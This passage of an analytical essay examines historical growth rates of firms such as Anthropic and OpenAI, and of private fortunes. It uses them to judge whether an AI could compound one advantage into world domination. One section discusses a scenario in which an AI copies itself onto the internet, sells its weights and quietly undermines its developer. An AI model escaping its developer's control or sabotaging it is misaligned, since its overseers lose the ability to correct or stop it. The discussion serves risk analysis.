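# How fast one advantage has grown into wealth and power, and which limits would bind an AI

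## What it means for an advantage to compound

An advantage compounds when its holder reinvests the gains from it, so that each gain enlarges the next. A shopkeeper with unusually cheap suppliers can open a second shop with the profits of the first, then two more with the profits of both. Some arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on this process. The assumption is that a system far better than people at one thing, such as trading, could turn that ability into money and the money into power before anyone stopped it.

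In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the end point its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its lead in technology and other means is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Bostrom also listed six "superpowers" that might give an AI this advantage. One is economic productivity, useful "for making money to spend on taking over the world", according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. An AI would not have to start with all six, since it might use one narrow skill to build the others.

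Dominating the world is hard, and may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Great capability alone is not enough. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, observed that the copies of an AI could together out-produce humanity without holding a decisive advantage, because different owners would control different copies. Most technologies have spread among different owners in this way. Grace also suggested looking for evidence in cases where people gained a decisive advantage over something smaller than the world. Companies, private fortunes, criminal enterprises and conquests are all candidates, and the questions for each are how fast a single advantage grew and what slowed it.

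### Edge, friction and the limit that binds

An edge is a single advantage that lets its holder earn or win more than rivals do from the same resources. If two funds each have a billion dollars, and one earns 15% a year while the other earns 7% because the first has a better forecasting model, that model is its edge. Friction is anything that keeps an edge from compounding as fast as it otherwise would, such as having to train new staff or build a factory. Sceptics of rapid AI-driven growth mostly argue from friction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports their view that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production and then be adopted in everyday practice.

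At any given moment, one friction, the binding limit, usually sets the actual speed of growth, and easing any other changes little. Suppose a workshop has orders for 100 machines a week, enough workers to make 60 and enough steel for 30. It can make only 30, however many more people it hires. With more steel it could make 60, at which point labour would become the binding limit. Similarly, a company that hands all its management to an AI may remove that friction completely and still grow no faster than before, if a shortage of electricity was holding it back.

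Which limit binds depends largely on whether the AI has a backer. A backed AI works for a firm or state that lends it legal standing, money and computers, while an unbacked AI pursues its own aims without the consent of any legal owner. A backed AI can sign contracts through its owner and rent a data centre openly, but the owner keeps the profits, and the AI's work is subject to the owner's lawyers and regulators. An unbacked AI has no property that a court would recognise, so it needs people or front companies to hold its money, and they can steal it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes to close part of this gap by giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. The hope is that steady trade would give AIs and humans more to gain from peace than from conflict. The same rights would also remove one of the larger obstacles to an AI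 building wealth for itself.

### Doubling times and catch-up times

If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to double, in years, is

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10% a year the doubling time is 7.3 years, and at 100% it is one year. Something that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year.

Now let a small party grow at rate g1 and a large one at a lower rate g2, and let the large one start with R times the resources. The small party draws level after t years, when (1 + g1)^t equals R × (1 + g2)^t. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the catch-up time:

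t = ln(R) / [ln(1 + g1) − ln(1 + g2)]

Because R enters only through its logarithm, very large gaps are easier to close than they look. If the gap is a thousand times wider, the small party needs only about ten more doublings relative to the large one.

A business that produces $1 million of value a year would need about 20 doublings to reach 1% of world output. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts world output of about $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates. One per cent of that is $1.26 trillion, a little over a million times the starting point. Twenty doublings take about 5 years at a doubling time of three months and 20 years at a doubling time of one year. World output also grows in the meantime. The IMF expected growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and the last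 column below uses that rate as g2 in the catch-up formula.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to reach 1% of output if the world stands still | Years if the world grows 3.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1,500% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 months | 300% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 year | 100% | 20 | 21 |
| 3 years | 26% | 61 | 70 |
| 7.3 years | 10% | 147 | 217 |

The world's own growth matters a lot to an ordinary investor but hardly at all to a very fast grower. A bigger start helps less than one might guess. Beginning with $1 billion rather than $1 million saves ten doublings, about as much as halving the doubling time would save. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on how long an enterprise can keep up its early pace.

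A grower with one per cent of world output doesn't dominate the world, but fewer than six further doublings would bring it to half. By then it would make up much of the economy it sells to and buys from, so the rest of the world could no longer be treated as a fixed background. In a guest note to Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and that even then it would have only a modest share of total output. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and the economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one innovation could open so wide a lead.

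Both formulas assume constant growth rates, which is where the argument about AI may differ from ordinary finance. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size never changes. Forethought, a research organisation, gives the example of the United States, whose output is eight times Britain's and would remain eight times as large. If an economy's growth rate rises with its size, the larger economy's relative lead widens. The simplest case is the curve Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the starting size and k is a constant. On this curve, the growth rate is proportional to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the larger economy's lead grows even though both economies follow the same equation.

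The same essay describes a hypothetical company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital (machines, buildings, robots) that can build more of itself. If this capital doubles every month, the company has $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The essay considers monthly doubling unlikely right after AI learns to do most human work. It estimates that doubling would probably take closer to a year, so the same growth would take nine years. A later addition treats faster doubling as more plausible if AI software first goes through a burst of improvement.

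In 2014, Grace asked the reading group why reinvested intelligence should be expected to explode when reinvested money merely grows. One reader answered that a mind improving its own design would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth, which seems steady to the people living through it, would look explosive to anyone from a premodern society. Historical cases can't settle the question, because the people who had an advantage could learn and hire but could not redesign their own brains.

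### The rogue employee

The result depends heavily on the numbers put into the formula, as a scenario from the AI safety literature shows. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) imagined a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars building an AI named Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. The escaped copy is an unbacked AI, and Alpha has between a hundred and a million times its resources. They compared the copy to a rogue employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund who has $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if shady dealing gave the employee twice the fund's yearly growth rate, they wrote, catching up would take 13 years.

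That figure depends on a very generous reading of "twice". Thirteen doublings make a factor of about 8,000, so the employee's capital has to double relative to the fund's every year. If the fund grows at 5%, the employee must make 110% a year for over a decade. A commenter, Hoagy, took the more natural reading, returns of 10% against 5%, and got 189 years. Hoagy should have divided by ln(1.10) − ln(1.05) instead of ln(1.05), which gives about 198 years.

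Hoagy's better point, made alongside the sum, was that an AI could gain control of capital by having investors hand it over, as well as by earning returns, and that this can happen much faster than yearly doubling. Hoagy's example is the asset manager BlackRock. This favours a backed AI, whose owner can take deposits and sign for them, because few investors would knowingly send savings to a program that nobody answers for.

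Xu and Shulman respond to their own story by arguing that cash is the wrong thing to count, so their case does not rest on the 13 years. The employee knows the fund's trading strategies, and by taking them to a rival may carry off closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. With R at 10 instead of 10,000, catching up takes about 50 years at 10% against 5%, or a little over three years on the generous reading. Alice is in a stronger position still, because it consists of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those weights are the product, and Alice could sell them to a competitor, Beta.

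They priced the sale at between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. They assumed that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times its training cost, that a second seller would halve the available profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. (The upper figure leaves out the halving and would be $750 billion with it.) Another commenter, Ben Pace, doubted that profits would fall by only half, since two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu conceded that this cost is very low for software, and had looked briefly for data on what happens in practice but found none. Alice might also have trouble getting paid in full, because it would be selling what the law regards as Alpha's property and could not sue Beta for withholding the rest of the money once Beta had a working copy.

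Donald Hobson objected to framing the question in terms of "resources", which he said assumes that an agent has a definite amount of them, can increase it only slowly by reinvesting, and is barely harmed by sabotage from anyone who has much less. He thought all of this plainly false, because thieves steal assets, and assets that nominally belong to one party can end up serving another. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, citing the conquistadors as evidence of what a small group can do against a much larger one, and preferred to list concrete advantages on each side. The copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work or quietly undermine the company. Alpha has to obey laws that the escaped copy can ignore, but it may find it easier to call on the government for armed force.

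The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the catch-up time as the minimum time a takeover could need, because the formula describes growth by reinvestment and doesn't cover theft or war. But taking wealth is not necessarily easy. Christiano had already answered a similar suggestion in the discussion under Grace's post, arguing that theft benefits only a party that is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought a state was considerably more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious repercussions.

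### Revenue, market value and the rest

Hobson's complaint also applies, less strongly, to the historical record, because each kind of success is measured in a different unit. In May 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia had a market value of $5.7 trillion, while Germany's gross domestic product (GDP) for that year was forecast at $5.45 trillion. As Yanatma (2026) explained in *Nvidia surpasses Germany*, the two numbers measure different things. GDP is what an economy produces in a year, while market value is what investors will pay today for a claim on all of a company's future profits. Market value can double because investors' mood changes, even if the company adds no factories or customers.

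Revenue isn't comparable with GDP either, because sales count the same goods repeatedly. The steel wire in a tyre, for example, appears in the sales of the steelmaker, the tyre maker and the car maker. In *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, De Grauwe and Camerman (2002) challenged the popular claim, based on comparing companies' sales with countries' GDP, that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations. They found that the value firms added themselves was only about 25% of sales in industrial companies and 35% in service companies. Measured by value added, the number of corporations in the top 100 fell to 37, and only two were in the top 50.

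Young companies report a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a year. If a company's revenue doubles every three months, its run rate in December is about 2.6 times its revenue for the year. A founder's net worth is mostly shares at market value, so it rises and falls with the share price. Headcount is hard to interpret without knowing what each person can do. A conqueror may nominally hold a territory but collect almost no tax from it.

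Confusing sales with value added makes a firm look up to four times too big, but this affects measurements of speed less than it might seem to. It is an error of two doublings out of 20, and it cancels out if the ratio of sales to value added holds steady and the same unit is used throughout. Switching units partway or treating size as power causes more trouble. De Grauwe and Camerman warned that size and power correlate only loosely and that power is much harder to measure. They also found that the sales of the 50 largest industrial companies grew slightly more slowly than the world economy between 1980 and 2000, and that about half the firms on the 1980 list had dropped off it by the end. If their advantages had compounded freely, those firms would have pulled away from everyone else. Friction outweighed their advantages during those two decades, though the data stop well before the present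 technology giants.

### What a list of winners can show

Record-holders are a biased sample. For every trader who turned a small stake into billions, others who seemed to have the same edge went broke, and nobody compiles lists of them. A list of record-holders therefore can't provide a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a defined class of past cases. Kokotajlo saw this problem with the conquistadors and argued that one conqueror might just have been lucky, but three from the same small region in one generation were too many to be a coincidence. This argument helps somewhat, but Kokotajlo still picked the three because they had won.

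The bias does much less harm when the aim is to learn how fast growth can be. Statisticians have a theory for estimating the largest value a quantity can take, and *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014) notes that the largest value in the sample is one of the most obvious estimators. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) estimates the limits of human sprinting from roughly the top 5% of performances, since slower ones provide little information about the limit.

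A record is more useful as a lower bound on what is possible than as an upper bound. It can never exceed the true maximum, and it is partly luck; *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) describes a world record as "itself a random extreme". Sprinting also appears to have a finite limit, which business may lack. Estimates for sprinting put the extreme value index, which describes how quickly the very best results thin out, at about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women, and a negative index implies a finite limit. Fortunes and company sizes have far heavier tails, which give no sign of a fixed limit short of the size of the economy itself. The fastest cases on record thus establish a speed that people have reached with human managers and human rivals. An AI would not belong to that population, and whether it could go faster depends on which frictions limited the record-holders.

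## The fastest-growing companies on record

Company accounts are the fullest record of how fast an advantage can compound, since publicly traded firms have to publish their sales. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024, and in autumn 2025 it projected $145 billion for 2029. That would require growth of 108% a year for five years, with sales doubling about every eleven months. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026), of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, tested this projection by looking up how often US public companies of similar size had grown that fast.

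### Base rates since 1950

Their sample has 18,897 five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 in which a firm started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars. On average, sales grew 7.0% a year, a rate that doubles sales in about ten years. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, was 10.6 percentage points, so a firm growing 28% a year was two standard deviations above the average. No firm in the sample grew 108% a year.

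Larger firms grew more slowly, and their growth rates varied less. For those starting with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion, growth averaged 5.7% over 4,385 periods, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points. Mauboussin and Callahan used this group to judge the software company Oracle's forecast that its cloud business would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. No company with starting sales of $5.6 billion or more had ever done that. The comparison slightly understates Oracle's chances, because a division can draw on its parent's money and customers.

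The spread of growth rates narrows with size partly because a large company has many products and regions, whose good and bad years offset each other. If a firm consisted of n equal units with independent fortunes, the standard deviation of its growth would be 1/√n of a single unit's. A firm with $10 billion of sales is nearly three times as large as one with $3.5 billion, so its standard deviation would be about 6 points, compared with 10.6 for the smaller firm. It is actually 9.6, which suggests that the parts of a company mostly rise and fall together. A company that depends on a single advantage is the extreme case, because it has nothing else to offset that advantage's success or failure.

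Larger companies also find it harder to grow by the same percentage. A company with $1 billion in sales can double by finding another $1 billion, perhaps by taking it from one competitor, but a company with $100 billion in sales has to find another $100 billion, which may be more than its whole market contains.

Company growth doesn't follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Mauboussin and Callahan found that about one in a thousand companies grew at 55% to 60% a year, or around nineteen in the sample. A normal curve with the same average and spread predicts about three in a million, so a sample of that size should contain none. The normal curve is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's projection, which was about 9.5 standard deviations above the average and would be practically impossible under that curve.

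These fat tails have several likely causes. The sample mixes electric utilities, whose sales hardly vary, with drug makers and software firms, whose sales vary a lot. A mixture of narrow and wide bell curves produces more extreme results than a single curve of medium width. Fast sales growth also tends to carry over somewhat from one year to the next. And a firm can double its sales at once by buying another firm.

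According to Morgan Stanley's follow-up report, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), most of the all-time leaders in sales growth grew through mergers and acquisitions. When two firms with $5 billion each in sales merge, the combined firm has $10 billion in sales, even though the total hasn't changed. The record for growth from an advantage alone must therefore be lower than the base rates suggest.

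### What "never" allows one to infer

That something has never happened in N cases doesn't make its probability zero. If the true chance in each case is p, the chance of seeing no instance in N independent cases is

(1 − p)^N

The chance of a blank record falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If p were much higher than 3/N, a blank record would be unlikely, so statisticians use 3/N as a rough upper limit. With 18,897 cases, the limit is about 1 in 6,300. Another common method, Laplace smoothing, gives a best guess of 1/(N + 2), or about 1 in 18,900, instead of an upper limit.

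In a podcast interview summarised by The Waiter's Pad (2018), Mauboussin said that none of the 313 examples in a reference class had achieved the growth some people expected of Amazon. By the rule of three, finding no cases among 313 is still compatible with a chance of about 1% (3/313).

Even the larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its periods overlap. A firm that stayed in the size range from 2000 to 2008 contributes nine five-year periods, and each shares four of its five years with the next. The 18,897 periods come from only 2,229 companies, about 8.5 periods each. If each company counts once, 3/N rises to about 1 in 740, and firms that went through the same booms and recessions are still counted as independent.

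The sample gains about 270 new periods for each starting year, so a chance of 1 in 6,300 per period would produce one such company about every 23 years. Seventy-five years of data can show that such growth is rare, but they can't distinguish an event that happens once in a generation from one that never happens. That difference matters little to an investor choosing a company, but it is central to whether any company could ever grow so fast.

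Mauboussin and Callahan wanted a number above zero because they were using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, and no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Two surprising years can greatly raise even a very low starting probability. Suppose a company starts with a 1 in 6,300 chance of success, then has a spectacular first year that every eventual success would have but only one failure in a hundred would. Its chance rises to about 1.6%. A second spectacular year, which every eventual success but only one failure in twenty would have, raises it to about 24%. The likelihoods in this example are invented for illustration.

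OpenAI soon had the first of these years, when its sales rose by about 250% in 2025 to roughly $13 billion. Mauboussin and Callahan acknowledged this, and that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok and four and a half years for Facebook, though many of those users pay nothing. They then repeated the test starting from 2025 sales. OpenAI had projected sales of $200 billion for 2030, which would require growth of 72.7% a year from $13 billion. They again found no case that fast among more than 16,400 periods in which a firm began with sales of at least $6.5 billion.

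The follow-up addressed readers' questions about inflation, the reference class and new technologies. The original growth rates are not adjusted for inflation, so a firm that sells the same goods every year appears to grow by 8% a year if prices rise by 8%. Adjusting for inflation would lower the historical rates and make OpenAI's projection look even more extreme, although the correction hardly matters at 108% a year.

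The choice of reference class matters more. The sample leaves out private and foreign firms, and OpenAI itself was private. ByteDance, the private Chinese company that created TikTok, grew from $1 billion of revenue in 2017 to $100 billion in 2023, according to the research firm FutureSearch, an average of about 115% a year. It is an imperfect counterexample, because it began below the $2 billion threshold and probably grew fastest at the start. Still, including it in the sample would have made OpenAI's projection look much less outlandish.

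Morgan Stanley noted in OpenAI's favour that businesses built on intangible assets, such as software, have shown they can grow fast. But the base rates already include the companies that exploited the many other disruptive innovations since 1950. The follow-up still called the forecasts highly improbable, though it accepted that past results don't make them unachievable.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

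Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, found only seven US companies in fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, taking seven years each, and Google took ten. Growing tenfold in seven years means growing 39% a year, or doubling about every two years and one month.

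Google had once grown much faster. Its revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*, doubling about every nine months. Between $10 billion and $100 billion, it doubled every three years. Google still had its edge in search advertising, but each further doubling needed far more advertisers. Epoch noted that two other companies that had reached $10 billion quickly, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, had yet to pass $40 billion.

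Later companies have grown faster than earlier ones. According to FutureSearch, Microsoft took 28 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook (now Meta) about 11 and ByteDance 6, a fall of roughly 40% per decade. The list is short and includes only companies that succeeded. Inflation also made $100 billion easier to reach in 2023 than in 2003, but it can explain only a small part of the fall. Whatever slowed Microsoft evidently slowed later companies less, even though human managers ran them all.

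### Anthropic and OpenAI

The two leading AI companies have since grown faster than any of these. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a run rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and passed $4 billion in the middle of that year, according to *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* (Palazzolo and Efrati). Its run rate was $9 billion by the end of the year and reached $19 billion in early March 2026, and Axios reported that it had passed $30 billion soon afterwards. It crossed $47 billion in May, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026). Over those roughly sixteen months, the run rate doubled about every three months.

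Axios looked for a company in any industry that had grown as quickly as Anthropic at its size without acquisitions, and found none. Standard Oil, for comparison, took 34 years to reach its near-monopoly. Axios also calculated that Anthropic added nearly four times as much in one quarter as Google did in its best three years, with $21 billion added to Anthropic's run rate and $5.6 billion to Google's annual revenue. Anthropic's quarter was remarkable for its speed and starting size, but compounding is measured in multiples, and Google's grew by more. Google's revenue grew fifteenfold in its three years, while Anthropic's run rate slightly more than tripled in its quarter, which is less than half as many doublings.

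Booked revenue is a better guide than run rate, because it covers whole quarters and follows standard accounting rules. Anthropic published its third-quarter figures as it prepared to go public. Each doubling time below is calculated from the revenue in that row and the row above.

| Quarter | Anthropic's booked revenue | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | – |
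| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 3.7 months |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 3.4 months |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.3 months |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 5.4 months |

Growth therefore sped up until the middle of 2026 and then slowed sharply. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that computing costs also pushed the company back into an operating loss that quarter. Four quarters at 47% would still multiply revenue by 4.6, whereas Google at its fastest multiplied its revenue by about 2.5 a year, from a far smaller base.

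*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a filing of 10 November that put the run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October, and calculates that it was about $71 billion a month earlier. At that rate of growth, 14% a month, it would double in a little over five months, about as fast as booked revenue. But the run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and growth since then implies a doubling time of about nine months.

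Anthropic's run rate can mislead because it is based on about one month of revenue. The company multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription revenue. Holidays can lower the result, and one busy month can raise it. Annualising revenue from the whole third quarter gives only about $68 billion. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

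OpenAI's growth has been much steadier than Google's. Epoch AI fitted curves to OpenAI's reported run rates and found that a change in growth rate at the end of 2023 fit better than one constant rate. From March 2023 to the end of that year, the run rate grew at a pace of 13.8 times a year. From then until August 2025, when it reached $13 billion, it grew 3.2 times a year (90% interval 3.0 to 3.4), doubling every seven months. It tripled again over the following year, to more than $40 billion in August 2026. OpenAI has therefore kept nearly the same doubling time since the end of 2023 while growing twentyfold.

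In February 2026 OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2030 from $200 billion to more than $280 billion (Ghaffary 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). To meet the projection that Mauboussin and Callahan first tested, $145 billion in 2029, revenue would now have to grow 83% a year from the 2025 figure, instead of the original 108%.

The two companies' sales figures are not quite comparable. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only the share the platform passes on. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI $80. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but it distorts Anthropic's growth rate only if the share of its sales made through cloud platforms changes.

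Some of Anthropic's growth also came at OpenAI's expense. To remove this effect, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch, 2026) adds the two companies' run rates together. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew at yearly rates of 3.1, 4.7 and 7.5 times over the three intervals, so its doubling time fell from about seven months to about four while the total rose fiftyfold. By interpolation, the total went from $10 billion to $100 billion in roughly sixteen months, compared with seven years for Tesla and Meta.

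Their combined total doesn't show clearly whether growth is still accelerating. It nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, according to You and Bye, though they thought the underlying reports were too imprecise to take such calculations literally. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, which came out later, make a slowdown more likely.

### A growth spurt or a new pattern

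Neither company has broken the five-year record yet, because neither has had five years at this size, but Anthropic is close. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. The fastest growth that Mauboussin and Callahan found for firms that large was 72.7% a year, which would multiply the run rate by about 15 in five years. Anthropic multiplied it by nine in ten months, and would break the record if it grew by only 14% a year from there until the end of 2030. It could still fall short, since customers who pay by usage can stop buying as quickly as they started.

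The two companies are more like one exception than two. They sell similar products, built with similar methods, to many of the same customers, and both grew because of the same advantage, the ability to train the most capable language models. It is uncertain how often that advantage can be renewed. You and Bye offered two readings. In one, growth comes in spurts, each of which starts when models become good enough for some new use. ChatGPT caused the first spurt, taking OpenAI from $28 million of revenue in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed. Coding agents, which write and test software largely by themselves, caused the second around the end of 2025. If so, growth should slow again until models become good enough for another new use.

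On the other reading, each improvement opens up more of the economy, and AI companies needn't run out of customers the way a search engine or a video app does. How long the growth lasts depends partly on how much of it comes from better models and how much from the spread of existing ones, because the spread of any one technology slows after a few years. Anthropic's accounts don't separate the two. According to Ehsan, the number of its customers paying $100,000 or more rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, about the same multiple as its revenue. Many of them may be new, but others could be existing customers who found more uses for the models.

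The growth also differs from compounding in the sense of reinvested profits. Mauboussin and Callahan cited reports that OpenAI's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $9 billion in 2025 and was expected to be minus $17 billion in 2026. Investors supplied the difference. This is the faster route that Hoagy pointed out. It depends on having a backer whom investors trust, so the speed of these two firms is weak evidence of how fast an AI acting alone could grow.

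If the combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal world output in about six years, by You and Bye's deliberately naive extrapolation. They used it to argue that within six years either the growth must slow or AI must have transformed the economy. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would have to double four times to reach 1% of world output, about $1.26 trillion. That would take under two years at the third quarter's pace and more than eight at the pace of Tesla and Meta. Reaching 1% in value added rather than revenue would take another one and a half to two doublings, if the ratios that De Grauwe and Camerman found apply to AI companies.

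The table below compares the cases. The AI companies' figures are run rates, except in the last row, which shows annualised booked revenue. The other companies' figures are annual sales. The shares of the world economy are based on sales, not value added. For the older cases, they are calculated using assumed world output of roughly $50 trillion in 2005 and $75 trillion to $105 trillion in the years when the other firms reached $100 billion.

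| Case | Starting size | Ending size | Time | Doubling time | Share of world economy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firm growing at the average rate | $3.5 billion | $4.9 billion | 5 years | 10 years | under 0.01% |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | $100 billion | 28 years | 4.2 years | 0.1% |
| Google, 2002–2005 | $0.4 billion | $6 billion | 3 years | 9 months | 0.01% |
| Google, later growth | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10 years | 3 years | 0.1% |
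| Tesla and Meta, each | $10 billion | $100 billion | 7 years | 2.1 years | 0.1% |
| ByteDance | $1 billion | $100 billion | 6 years | 11 months | 0.1% |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to August 2026 | $2 billion | $40 billion | 32 months | 7.4 months | 0.03% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined, January 2024 to August 2026 | $2.1 billion | $105 billion | 32 months | 5.7 months | 0.08% |
| Anthropic, January 2025 to October 2026 | $1 billion | $81 billion | 22 months | 3.5 months | 0.06% |
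| Anthropic, second to third quarter of 2026 | $46 billion | $68 billion | 3 months | 5.4 months | 0.05% |

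## The fastest private fortunes, and why trading profits stop compounding

Most people who became very rich from a single advantage either owned part of a fast-growing company or traded. An owner's wealth can grow as quickly as investors raise their expectations, but the owner can't spend much of it at once without pushing the share price down or giving up control. Trading turns an advantage into money most directly, because the profits come in cash and a trader needs no factory, sales force or customers.

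### Founders and their shares

At its peak, the fortune of John D. Rockefeller, who founded Standard Oil in 1870, equalled about 1.5% of American GDP, according to The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*. The same share of today's American GDP of roughly $32 trillion would be about $480 billion. Larry Page, who co-founded Google in 1998, held shares worth roughly $4 billion when the company went public in 2004. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*, put Page's wealth at about $297 billion in October 2026, so it had doubled about every three and a half years.

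Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, when the rocket company SpaceX went public. Its shares opened at $150 and took his fortune to almost $1.05 trillion, according to South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026). The fortune was $1.32 trillion on 16 June, $957 billion eight days later, $683.6 billion at the start of August and $1.04 trillion by early October. It grew 52% in the two months from August to October. At that pace a fortune doubles every three and a third months, about as fast as Anthropic's run rate grew. But the gain recovered only part of a 48% loss in the seven weeks before August. Musk also did not fully own about 1.3 billion of his 4.76 billion SpaceX shares, because they had yet to vest. Those shares made up roughly $240 billion of the October total.

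Excluding fortunes built on fraud, such as that of the crypto exchange FTX's founder, some of the fastest recent ones come from AI. Anthropic's seven founders became billionaires in March 2025, when investors valued the four-year-old company at $61.5 billion (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders*). Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. A day later, each founder held shares worth about $20 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Their wealth had grown nearly twentyfold in 20 months, doubling about every five months.

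Some of this growth came from investors repricing the same shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each founder's stake of about 240 million shares at $14 billion less than four weeks before the listing. The stake was worth about $24 billion at the first day's closing price and about $20 billion by the following afternoon. Each founder sold 3.38 million shares in the offering, or 1.4% of the holding, for about $280 million. Restrictions on further sales last up to a year. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, though the pledges aren't legally binding.

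Selling shares normally means giving up votes as well. Anthropic's founders have largely avoided this through a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. They keep it as long as they together retain at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing, so they could sell nearly all of those shares and still control the company if they agreed with one another. The financial gains were spread more widely than control. Amazon and Google, whose funding helped make the growth possible, held stakes worth about $316 billion, more than twice the founders' combined $142 billion.

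### AI's leaders and earlier tycoons

The Economist compared power as well as wealth by picking the five leading people in each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet. It scored them on the revenue, employment and market value of their companies at their peak, on their personal wealth, and on its own judgement of how fully they controlled the company. It measured each quantity against a benchmark from the time, such as GDP or population.

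Henry Ford ranked first. His wealth was well over 1% of American GDP, his company employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925, and his family owned all of it after 1919. Rockefeller was richer but employed far fewer people. Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth, Musk eighth, mainly for cars and rockets, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 11th, mainly for social media. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's work on AI, ranked in the bottom half.

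The Economist gave two reasons for ranking the three AI leaders low: their laboratories have few workers, and none of them had anything like Ford's control. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, Amodei owned a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis has superiors at Google. Anthropic's listing has since weakened the point about control, though Amodei shares the deciding votes with six others. Employment is a more doubtful measure of power, because a company whose product does the work of employees could become very powerful with a small staff. The ranking also compares earlier tycoons at their peak with AI leaders who may be near the start. It does show that AI's leaders are still far behind on profit. Ten years after its founding, Ford's company earned about $1 billion a year in today's money, whereas OpenAI at the same age had yet to make a profit.

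### How fast a trader's money could grow

A trader with an edge has to decide how much to stake. Small stakes waste the edge, while large ones risk losses that leave little money to recover with. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, solved the problem for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable line. He proved that the gambler's money can grow no faster, over the long run, than the rate at which the line transmits information. In the simplest case the gambler makes even-money bets and wins each with probability p. Staking a fraction f of the money each time gives an average logarithmic growth per bet of

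p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

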